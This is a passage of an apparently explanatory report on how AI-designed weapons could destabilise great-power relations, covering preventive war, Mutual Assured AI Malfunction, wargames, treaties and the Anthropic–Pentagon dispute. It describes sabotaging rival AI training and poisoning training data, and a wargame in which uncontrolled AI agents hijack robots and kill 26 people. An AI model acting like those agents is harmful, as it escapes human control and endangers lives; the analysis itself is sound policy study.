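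Their main case is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons after the invasion. Saddam Hussein had been vague about Iraq's weapons, partly because he wanted Iran to fear him, and this helped the United States make the case for war.

A government could attack the wrong target without being reckless. Suppose a rival's secret weapon would do 40 units of damage to the government's position, and a strike certain to stop the programme would do 10. Striking then does less expected damage than waiting whenever the government puts the chance that the programme exists above 25 per cent. If governments always attacked when that chance reached 25 per cent, and their estimates were accurate, three out of four attacks would hit a country with no such programme.

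AI could make these estimates harder. Weapons research has usually needed many people, large budgets and special sites, all of which foreign spies can look for. Pruet and colleagues point out that an advance made inside a small data centre might be essentially impossible to see from outside. A satellite image shows the building and its cooling units, but not whether its computers are designing batteries for cars or torpedoes.

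Most physical weapons would be harder to keep secret, because engineers still have to build and test them. A rival might notice a new factory or unusual trials at sea years before the weapon entered service. But the rival might not know what the weapon could do, and a government that sees only part of a programme can easily imagine the worst.

Secret advances could also cause war without any preventive motive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems. That state might refuse a compromise it would have accepted if it had known its real position, while the other side, confident of winning, demands more. This is Fearon's problem of private information. The other side can't simply reveal the breach, because the victim would then repair the flaw.

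### Preventive attacks that happened and those that did not

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 fits the theory well. Congress had authorised a huge naval expansion in 1940, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. An American oil embargo made waiting even worse for Japan. Japan attacked even though the United States was much richer and many Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war.

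Britain, by contrast, chose not to strike first during its naval race with Germany. In 1904 Admiral John Fisher suggested destroying the growing German fleet in its harbours without warning. King Edward VII reportedly told him that he must be mad. Britain could wait because it was rich enough to build more ships, and it kept its lead.

The American nuclear monopoly is a harder test. Soviet nuclear weapons would obviously reduce American power, and some influential people wanted to act first. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, argued that if any country that was not a firm ally began making atomic weapons, a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy its capacity to make them. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known for his pacifism, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Biographers still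 disagree about whether he wanted more than a threat.

The theory can explain part of the American decision not to attack. The United States had too few bombs to count on forcing the Soviet Union to surrender, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. War was therefore less attractive than the American nuclear monopoly might suggest. American officials also thought the Soviet Union was still several years from having a bomb, and the first Soviet test came before the question of whether to attack had become urgent.

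But the debate continued after the test, while the American arsenal was still far larger. In April 1950 a major policy paper, NSC-68, rejected preventive war partly because it would probably not defeat the Soviet Union and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. President Truman publicly ruled it out that September. The formula does not include moral objections, though someone could count them as a cost of war. If any such objection can be added after a decision, the theory is useful for explaining decisions but much weaker at predicting them.

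The United States faced a similar choice over China. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet government about joint action against China's nuclear programme, but the Soviets were not interested. In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. In 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons and was fighting the Soviet Union on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack.

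Attacks on nuclear programmes have been more common where the target was weak. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The results varied. Syria did not rebuild its reactor, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the 1981 strike led Saddam Hussein to replace a hesitant programme with a larger, secret one. The strikes on Iran did not end the conflict either, and all three countries were at war again in 2026. An attack can delay a programme but also make the government behind it more determined and harder to monitor.

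These cases are too few to show how likely war is, and governments often have several motives for war. Still, they suggest that the harm an attacker expected to suffer has mattered at least as much as the size of the feared shift. The United States and China are both nuclear powers, so their rivalry resembles the Soviet-Chinese crisis of 1969 more than Israel's raid on Iraq. A large state would find it much easier to attack a small one that was using AI to develop missiles or drones.

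*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two further reasons to doubt that the United States and China would go to war. Their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking the other over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and either country might take a similar risk if the other's AI were visibly improving very fast. Taiwan makes the rivalry more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. A crisis over the island could turn into a war without either country deciding to fight over AI.

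### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals could stop a dangerous AI project without a war. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A state that built superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it kept or lost control of the system, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. A government that expected sabotage would see little point in trying to dominate the others.

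The paper sets out a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spying on a developer's messages, staff and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as hacking that quietly spoils a model during training.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The paper cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, as a precedent for sabotage. It argues that preventing sabotage would be much harder than carrying it out. A data centre buried deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies, hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it.

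MAIM would deal with the commitment problem by stopping the shift in power, so that nobody had to trust a promise about the future. It would work only if the project were visible and the cost of stopping it were low, the two conditions in Debs and Monteiro's argument. But a low cost might also lead to attacks on many harmless projects. In the earlier calculation, cutting the cost of a strike from 10 units to 1 would make it worthwhile at a suspicion of only 2.5 per cent.

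Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that there is no obvious point at which to attack, because AI progress consists of many small steps rather than a clear event like a nuclear test. *Superintelligence Strategy* answers that states should distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary services, and could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. It identifies fully automated AI research as the most dangerous project, because it could improve AI faster than people can follow. Full automation is a clearer red line than general progress, but companies are approaching it gradually, automating one task after another.

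The red line is even less clear for weapons design. Los Alamos installed an existing OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer. To prevent this by sabotaging the model's training, a rival would have had to act before anyone knew how the laboratory would use the model. An abrupt leap to superintelligence might give a rival a single project to sabotage, but there would be no such project if a state used ordinary models to design a long series of better coatings, sensors and drones.

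Another weakness in the argument is that a rival's progress may be hard to detect. The RAND essay says it is hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI being reliable enough to justify starting a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* replies that spying on most AI companies requires only an undisclosed flaw in common office software or a phone. This is plausible for a company with thousands of employees but less so for a secret government project with tighter security. Spies who read a company's messages would also have to judge whether its researchers were right about their own progress.

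The RAND essay also doubts that the United States or China could carry out the threat. Neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and a threat to start a nuclear war over a data centre is hard to believe. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers physical attacks probably unnecessary and recommends better cyberweapons instead. It proposes that rivals limit escalation by making the escalation ladder clear in advance and building large data centres far from cities.

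Cyberattacks avoid the worst risks but may be too weak to stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a damaged run may only set them back by weeks. Covert sabotage is also a poor warning. The paper points out that training is unpredictable enough for an attack to pass as an ordinary fault, but a government that blames a software bug will not learn that its rival is willing to attack. If it suspects sabotage, it may blame the wrong country. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, makes the related point that threats of retaliation can do little to deter attacks whose source remains hidden.

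The critics' objections are stronger against MAIM as a deterrent than against the prediction that states will try sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, the outcome that incentives mainly push both sides towards. Wonder weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike make the race less stable. Rivals could therefore spend years damaging each other's projects without persuading anyone to stop, and each attack would carry some risk of escalation.

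### What officials and analysts did in exercises

Nobody has faced a real crisis over AGI, so researchers have simulated them. RAND has run hundreds of these simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In a typical session, ten to sixteen people play senior American officials for two hours. They receive intelligence about a crisis, discuss what it means and recommend a response to the president, and then the crisis takes a new turn.

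Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six sessions that came close to the problem of preventive war. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted the government's support.

The players' advice depended heavily on what they believed AGI would do. Those who thought it would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. All the players had to judge technical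 claims they could not easily check, including one from a company with an obvious interest in being believed.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of another scenario, in which a cyberattack hijacked vehicles, drones and robots and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players did not know at first who or what was responsible, and this uncertainty dominated the sessions. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If the cause was an AI system outside anyone's control, they wanted rapid cooperation with China, which they could hardly combine with the first response. Fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive, preventive measures.

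The culprit in the scenario eventually turned out to be a group of uncontrolled AI agents. By then, a government that had blamed China in the first hours might have been fighting China, the country whose help it needed most.

These exercises are better evidence about how people reason than about how likely war is. RAND wrote the crises, and nobody played the Chinese government, so players could not bargain with it or see how it reacted to their plans. Of the 50 people in the Los Angeles sessions, 33 were analysts and only seven were current or former senior officials. None of the players faced real consequences for a mistake. The scenarios also concerned AGI and cyberattacks, not AI-designed weapons.

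In another game, Intelligence Rising, some teams play rival governments. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say they have become more concerned about this over time. Players may attack more readily than real leaders would, but they attacked because they expected to be weaker later, as Fearon's theory predicts.

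## What would happen to treaties, alliances and smaller states?

Weapons that arrived faster than governments could adjust would weaken the international order even if nobody used them. Treaties that list particular weapons would be the easiest to get around, and negotiating new ones takes years. America's allies might trust its protection less or depend on it more, and a few might consider building nuclear weapons. Most other states already buy their weapons abroad, so AI would mainly make them more dependent on foreign suppliers and also on the private companies that build the best models.

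### What treaties count and what they ban

Until February 2026, New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, and to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The treaty defined every item it counted. An intercontinental missile, for example, was a land-based ballistic missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Some of its counting rules were openly artificial. A bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry twenty, partly because bombers are not normally loaded with nuclear weapons.

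Engineers can design weapons that fall outside a treaty's limits, even when inspectors can verify those limits. Poseidon, the Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, fell outside New START because it is neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber. Either side could raise a new kind of strategic weapon in a joint commission, but the other side did not have to accept any limit on it. A gap in the 1919 Treaty of Versailles had larger consequences. The treaty restricted Germany's artillery, tanks and aircraft in detail but did not mention long-range rockets. That was one reason the German army began funding rocket research around 1930, which led to the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile.

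The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons by purpose. Under its "general purpose criterion", a toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and holds it in types and amounts that suit that use. A poison that nobody had imagined in 1993 is therefore illegal as a weapon from the day someone makes it. The convention also has lists, but they mainly determine which chemicals are subject to routine declarations and inspections. Using the nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 was already illegal, although members did not add agents of its kind to the lists until 2019.

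AI could make lists of controlled chemicals go out of date much faster. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reported that a drug-design model proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours. Some were known nerve agents and many were new. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many would work. No committee could list new chemicals at that rate, but the general purpose criterion covers them even if they are unlisted.

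Rules based on purpose are harder to enforce than limits on weapon numbers, because satellite images can reveal missile silos but not a chemist's intentions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose, and it has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

Governments can also disagree about how a broad rule applies to a new technology. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences defined them as systems to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop space-based lasers, argued that the treaty allowed it to develop and test systems based on new physical principles. Many senators and former negotiators rejected this reading. An AI-designed missile shield could start a similar argument under such a treaty,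 but none has been in force since the United States left this one in 2002.

Many advances AI might bring would fall outside both kinds of rule because they are neither launchers nor poisons. Examples include better batteries, radar-absorbing coatings and networks of submarine-hunting sensors. Such a network might upset the nuclear balance more than a hundred extra warheads would, yet New START would not have limited it.

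### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but has reviewed its own weapons since the 1970s. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at military targets.

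Legal reviews of new weapons do not assess whether a weapon makes war more likely. A sensor that exposed every missile submarine would injure nobody, so a reviewer would probably have no legal reason to reject it. Governments also review their own weapons, usually in secret, and researchers have found only a minority of treaty members that do so regularly.

Faster design would make even these limited reviews harder. If a review takes three months and engineers release new guidance software every two weeks, the version that lawyers approve will be about six releases out of date. Lawyers could limit their reviews to changes that affect how a weapon finds and hits its targets, but a small change in software can have unexpected effects. AI could help by running thousands of simulated attacks with each version, which would give lawyers more evidence than a few live firings.

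### How slowly governments agree on rules

When New START expired, the United States and Russia had no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast episode released that week, mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that negotiations had still not begun in late September. The Kremlin's spokesman wanted an early start because he expected the talks to be long and meticulous. President Trump pushed for a treaty that included China, but China resisted, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). In November, the three leaders promised to discuss nuclear risks,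 which is the main result so far.

New START also allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A government that knows less about its rival's existing missiles will find it harder to judge rumours about new ones.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, show how long new rules can take. In November 2013, governments agreed to discuss the subject. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules. Such an accord would not cover weapons that AI had only helped to design. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria,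 had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The talks take place under a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the text, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Governments have sometimes moved much faster. Members of the same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies used them widely. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines avoided the convention's consensus rule by negotiating outside it, and had a treaty within 14 months of starting in 1996.

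States agree on rules for a weapon quickly when the major powers see little use for it or when other states go ahead without them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and five members that border Russia have since left it, citing the threat from Moscow. States would be unlikely to agree quickly to limit a weapon that promised a large advantage, and a treaty without the countries most able to build it would have little effect.

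### Allies under American protection

Extended deterrence is a promise to defend another country, if necessary with nuclear weapons, so that nobody attacks it. Allies have always had reasons to doubt the promise. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. France had tested its own atomic bomb the year before.

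AI-designed weapons could make a promise to defend an ally more or less credible. If China could reliably sink American aircraft carriers far out in the Pacific, defending Japan would be more dangerous for the United States, and Japan might doubt that help would come. If the United States had an effective missile shield, it would risk less by defending Japan, and Japan would have more reason to believe its promise. But Japan would then depend more heavily on Washington and might have less influence over how Washington used its new freedom to act. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described two competing fears among allies: being abandoned by a partner and being dragged into its wars. A large American lead in weapons design could make allies less afraid of abandonment but more afraid of being drawn into an American war.

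Allies would also have to judge secret programmes that they could not inspect. If rumours spread that China had learned to track submarines, the American government could assure South Korea that American submarines were still safe, but it might be unable to prove this without revealing how they avoid detection.

American allies have already seen how quickly they can lose access to American AI. The June ban on foreigners using Anthropic's strongest models covered even some of the engineers who had built them. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article republished by the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the government lifted the ban two weeks later without a public explanation. It adds that tight controls could drive Europeans towards Chinese models. Such a ban could stop the work of allied engineers who were designing weapons with an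 American model. They could keep an open-weight model in reserve, but the best ones are Chinese, and few NATO defence ministries would welcome their use.

### Would more states want nuclear weapons?

An ally that no longer trusted American protection might decide to build its own bomb. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and gave it up later in the decade under American pressure. In recent polls, roughly seven in ten South Koreans have supported having nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty alone would not stop a determined government, because a member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

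AI would not remove the main practical obstacle to building a national nuclear arsenal, which is obtaining the nuclear material. The new arsenal would also start small, and better sensors threaten small arsenals most. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine had a 54 per cent chance of finding all twelve. Against a new nuclear power with one submarine at sea, the same attacker would have a 95 per cent chance. The technology that made an ally doubt American protection could therefore also make a national arsenal less useful as a replacement. The country would risk a preventive attack while building the arsenal.

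Such a country has less drastic choices. It could buy more conventional missiles, as South Korea has, or keep a civilian nuclear industry that would let it build a bomb fairly quickly. European states could also seek protection from Britain and France. In 2025 President Macron offered to discuss how French nuclear weapons might protect other European countries.

Past predictions of rapid nuclear spread have been wrong. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. But American protection is one of the usual explanations for this restraint, so the record is less reassuring if AI weakens that protection. The pressure to build nuclear weapons would probably be greatest on a few rich allies with advanced nuclear industries and dangerous neighbours, such as South Korea and Japan. Most other countries have neither the means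 nor such a strong motive.

### States without frontier AI

Most countries have neither an American security guarantee nor a company that builds frontier models. Some people argue that these countries risk becoming militarily irrelevant. If AI makes weapons go out of date much faster, a country without a good model of its own will have to rent one or buy finished weapons abroad. It could lose access to either in a crisis, and more powerful states could then ignore its wishes.

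Most small states have never designed their own fighters or missiles, so AI-enabled weapons design would only increase their existing dependence on other countries. They could use open-weight models that are only months behind the leading ones, and cheap drones have already let weaker states inflict heavy losses on stronger ones. The change would matter more for middle powers such as Britain, France and Japan, which design advanced weapons and could lose that ability.

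Bego (2026) expects power over AI to become less concentrated. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper from the British research institute Chatham House, she distinguishes three races: to build the most advanced AI, to spread it through the economy, and to find uses for it. The United States and China lead the first, but she thinks China and smaller countries are better placed in the other two. She points to growing industries in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine that develop AI for civilian and military use. If investors lost faith in expensive frontier models, cheaper open models would become more attractive and smaller countries would benefit.

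By one estimate that Bego cites, defence start-ups in America and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Large American technology companies still spent about forty times as much in 2025, over $300 billion, on data centres and other infrastructure. Her paper deliberately leaves out artificial general intelligence and how well AI works on the battlefield, so it is useful evidence about the next few years but does not answer the argument that whoever makes a sudden leap in AI would leave everyone else behind.

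The cheapest option for a state without frontier AI is to align itself with one that has it. The weaker state gets models, chips and perhaps weapons, but it depends on its patron's politics. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, notes that Indian developers lost two American models overnight during the June ban. A country could protect itself by signing contracts with both American and Chinese suppliers, but each might refuse to share its most sensitive technology with the other's customer.

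Several countries could instead build a model together and share the cost of computing. Judging by joint weapons programmes, this might be slow. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain began planning the Eurofighter in the 1980s, and it entered service in 2003 after long disputes over cost and who would do the work. A shared AI model would not need assembly lines in four countries, but the partners would still have to agree on where to put the computers, who could use them for secret work and which weapons the model would help design.

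A few countries can also withhold supplies. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan produces most of those chips. Bego observes that more governments are trying to develop such "chokepoints". Withholding supplies works slowly, because a rival can keep using the machines and chips it already has. It also invites retaliation. For example, ASML's machines contain American components and Taiwan relies on American help against China, so neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan could easily withhold supplies from the United States.

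Bego warns that the search for independence could split the world into politically aligned AI blocs with incompatible systems. This could leave allied armies unable to share targets or software updates. It would also reduce trust between rival blocs and give their governments fewer reasons to share information about new dangers.

### When a company has what the military wants

Governments ran the programmes that built the first nuclear weapons, but frontier models are built by private companies that sell them widely. A military that wants to use one usually has to agree terms with its maker, and the two sides can disagree, as the Pentagon and Anthropic have.

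The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it three days to drop those too. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

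Just before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life and that the law has not caught up. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical for national defence but considers today's models too unreliable to control them. He also points out that Hegseth had threatened both to ban Claude as a security risk and to compel Anthropic to supply it as essential to national security.

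The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, not a supplier, decides how to fight. Hegseth noted that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use the missiles it makes. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the military wanted either of the disputed uses. The German broadcaster DW quotes him as saying the military "has no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on practical grounds, arguing that commanders face uncertainty if the maker of an AI system they rely on keeps control over lawful military uses.

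The Raytheon comparison is imperfect because a language model, unlike a missile, can refuse a task. According to the California court, Anthropic could not technically enforce its contract terms on the Pentagon or see how the Pentagon used its models. But the federal appeals court in Washington noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

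These two courts reached opposite results in separate cases under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. On 25 September the appeals court upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority left it to the president and the defence secretary to weigh security risks. The dissenting judge said that the law concerned suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, rather than a contractor openly enforcing its terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, when the request was still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s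 Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to others. Mythos, Anthropic's best hacking model, has been harder to give up. In August the National Security Agency was still using it on an "experimental" basis, and a former official said that stopping would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

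A company's power to refuse therefore depends on how easily the government can replace it. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions covers weapons design in general, but a company with a clear lead in that field would have similar leverage, and the government would have a strong reason to compel it to cooperate. The government has already tried to limit such leverage. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a presidential memorandum in June directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or alter an AI system that troops depend on. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* adds that the government plans to bring in several competing suppliers quickly so that it never depends on one.

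### An order that has absorbed new weapons before

Governments signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test. The Charter has remained in force through the arrival of hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles and precision weapons. Each of these weapons caused alarm, but the great powers still avoided all-out war with one another. People who doubt that AI would break the international order can point to this record.

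Adjusting took a long time, though. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, but it and the United States did not agree to limit such missiles until 1972. If weapons of similar importance came ten times faster, governments would have eighteen months to make an adjustment that took fifteen years. Pruet and colleagues also recall that the early Cold War involved "harrowing close calls" and a great deal of luck. Historians can study only the world in which that luck held, so the absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence of how likely one was.

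AI-designed weapons would be one of many strains on treaties and alliances, and perhaps not the largest, since both had already weakened for other reasons. NATO survived when Soviet missiles first became able to reach American cities, although France left its military command in 1966. If a similar shock came now, NATO members would already have other reasons to doubt that the United States would defend them, such as Trump's closeness to Putin.

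## What could keep the balance stable?

None of the current proposals looks sufficient alone. Export controls can slow a rival, but they may also make it more afraid. Promises of restraint and arms treaties are hard to make credible, and the chips that could help verify them are not ready. Safeguards in AI models can stop some small groups, but not large states with their own models. Governments have so far agreed mainly on voluntary steps to make AI models safer, none of which limits their own weapons research.

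### Keeping a lead

The United States tries to stay ahead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, which limits the computing power available there for automated design. But limits on shipments did not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centres in other countries.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is intended to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure American regulators use to compare chips. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or less than 1 per cent of the computing power that Cottier and Bye estimated for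 the Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that some would end up in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

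Anthropic supports this general approach, arguing that protecting democracies' advantage in chips and chipmaking equipment can slow the progress of "authoritarian AI". The company also has a commercial interest in slowing its Chinese competitors.

A lead in chips is worth less if a rival can steal a finished model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to some weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the security the administration planned to require at certain foreign data centres, which would have prevented even employees with physical access from copying a model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce these rules, and the November rule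 formally removes the export category for weights. Protecting weights now depends more on the companies that own them.

A rival may see export controls as proof that the leader intends to stay ahead for good. Pimpale lists ways a lagging country could respond to a growing gap, including disrupting the leader's supply chain and corrupting its models' training data. He warns that such measures work only if the country acts before the leader has trained sufficiently capable AI. Successful export controls might therefore encourage sabotage, even though they are partly meant to make it unnecessary.

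Supporters can reply that giving up the lead would be dangerous too. Anthropic's chief executive has warned that the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to China's military and security services. The controls also work gradually, which gives both sides time to adjust. They seem so far to have limited China's computing power much more than the quality of its models, so they would mainly slow the weapons research that needs the most computing.

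### Showing restraint

A leading state could also try to reassure its rivals while keeping its lead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might show that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. This would be meant to protect the United States by giving others less reason to attack first. Washington set a precedent during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

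A promise is credible only if a government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 units of value by dominating its rivals and lose 30 in reputation by breaking a public promise. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough and then break it. The promise would hold only if the loss reached 100. Spending 30 in advance as a sign of good faith would not make the promise more credible, because the money would be gone whether or not the government kept its word. An aggressive government would be especially willing to spend it, since it needs its rivals to stay calm until it is ready.

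AI makes this harder in two ways. A penalty that looks large today might be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Intentions can also change, so a rival that trusts the current president might still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would affect either of them.

Patell and Guest propose combining several modest measures that the United States could take soon:

- Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI models should behave.
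- Tell more members of Congress about the most secret weapons programmes. The defence secretary can currently restrict some information to a few committee leaders and staff.
- Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike.
- Appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint.

The wording of such laws would matter. A bill proposed in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict partly as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. A first strike with AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and end within hours, so under that definition the president might not have to consult anyone. New rules for AI-designed weapons could also convince rivals that such weapons were coming.

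Stronger guarantees would be much harder to arrange. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force. The United States could also build missiles that disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace, though the rival would have to be sure that it was not secretly building ordinary ones. A first strike could automatically shut down some of the attacker's own data centres, much as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed UN sanctions to return automatically after a serious breach. But an enemy might fake evidence of a strike to trigger the shutdown. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept arrangements like these today.

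They concede that restraint is least convincing when rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, but reply that real governments would be much less certain. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units if the United States overpowered it and 10 in a preventive war. It would then attack if it thought the chance of being overpowered was above 10 per cent. Suppose it believes there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain one if it is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use it once gained. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent, so the rival attacks. To prevent the war, restraint would only need to lower the chance that the United States would use its advantage from 50 to just under 40 per cent. If the rival were certain that an advantage was possible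 and that the United States would gain it, restraint would have to lower that chance below 10 per cent.

The figures are invented, and no government could estimate such chances so precisely. But they show why modest reassurance could be useful even if no promise was fully credible. A rival that expected to catch up would also need reassurance for only a few years.

### Limiting the weapons by treaty

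A state could try to limit another country's weapons instead of relying on its intentions. Pimpale suggests that the United States and China could cap satellite networks, missile interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that they would, because the country in the lead has no reason to join a treaty that would benefit only the laggard. In his view, traditional arms control has worked only where both sides gave something up.

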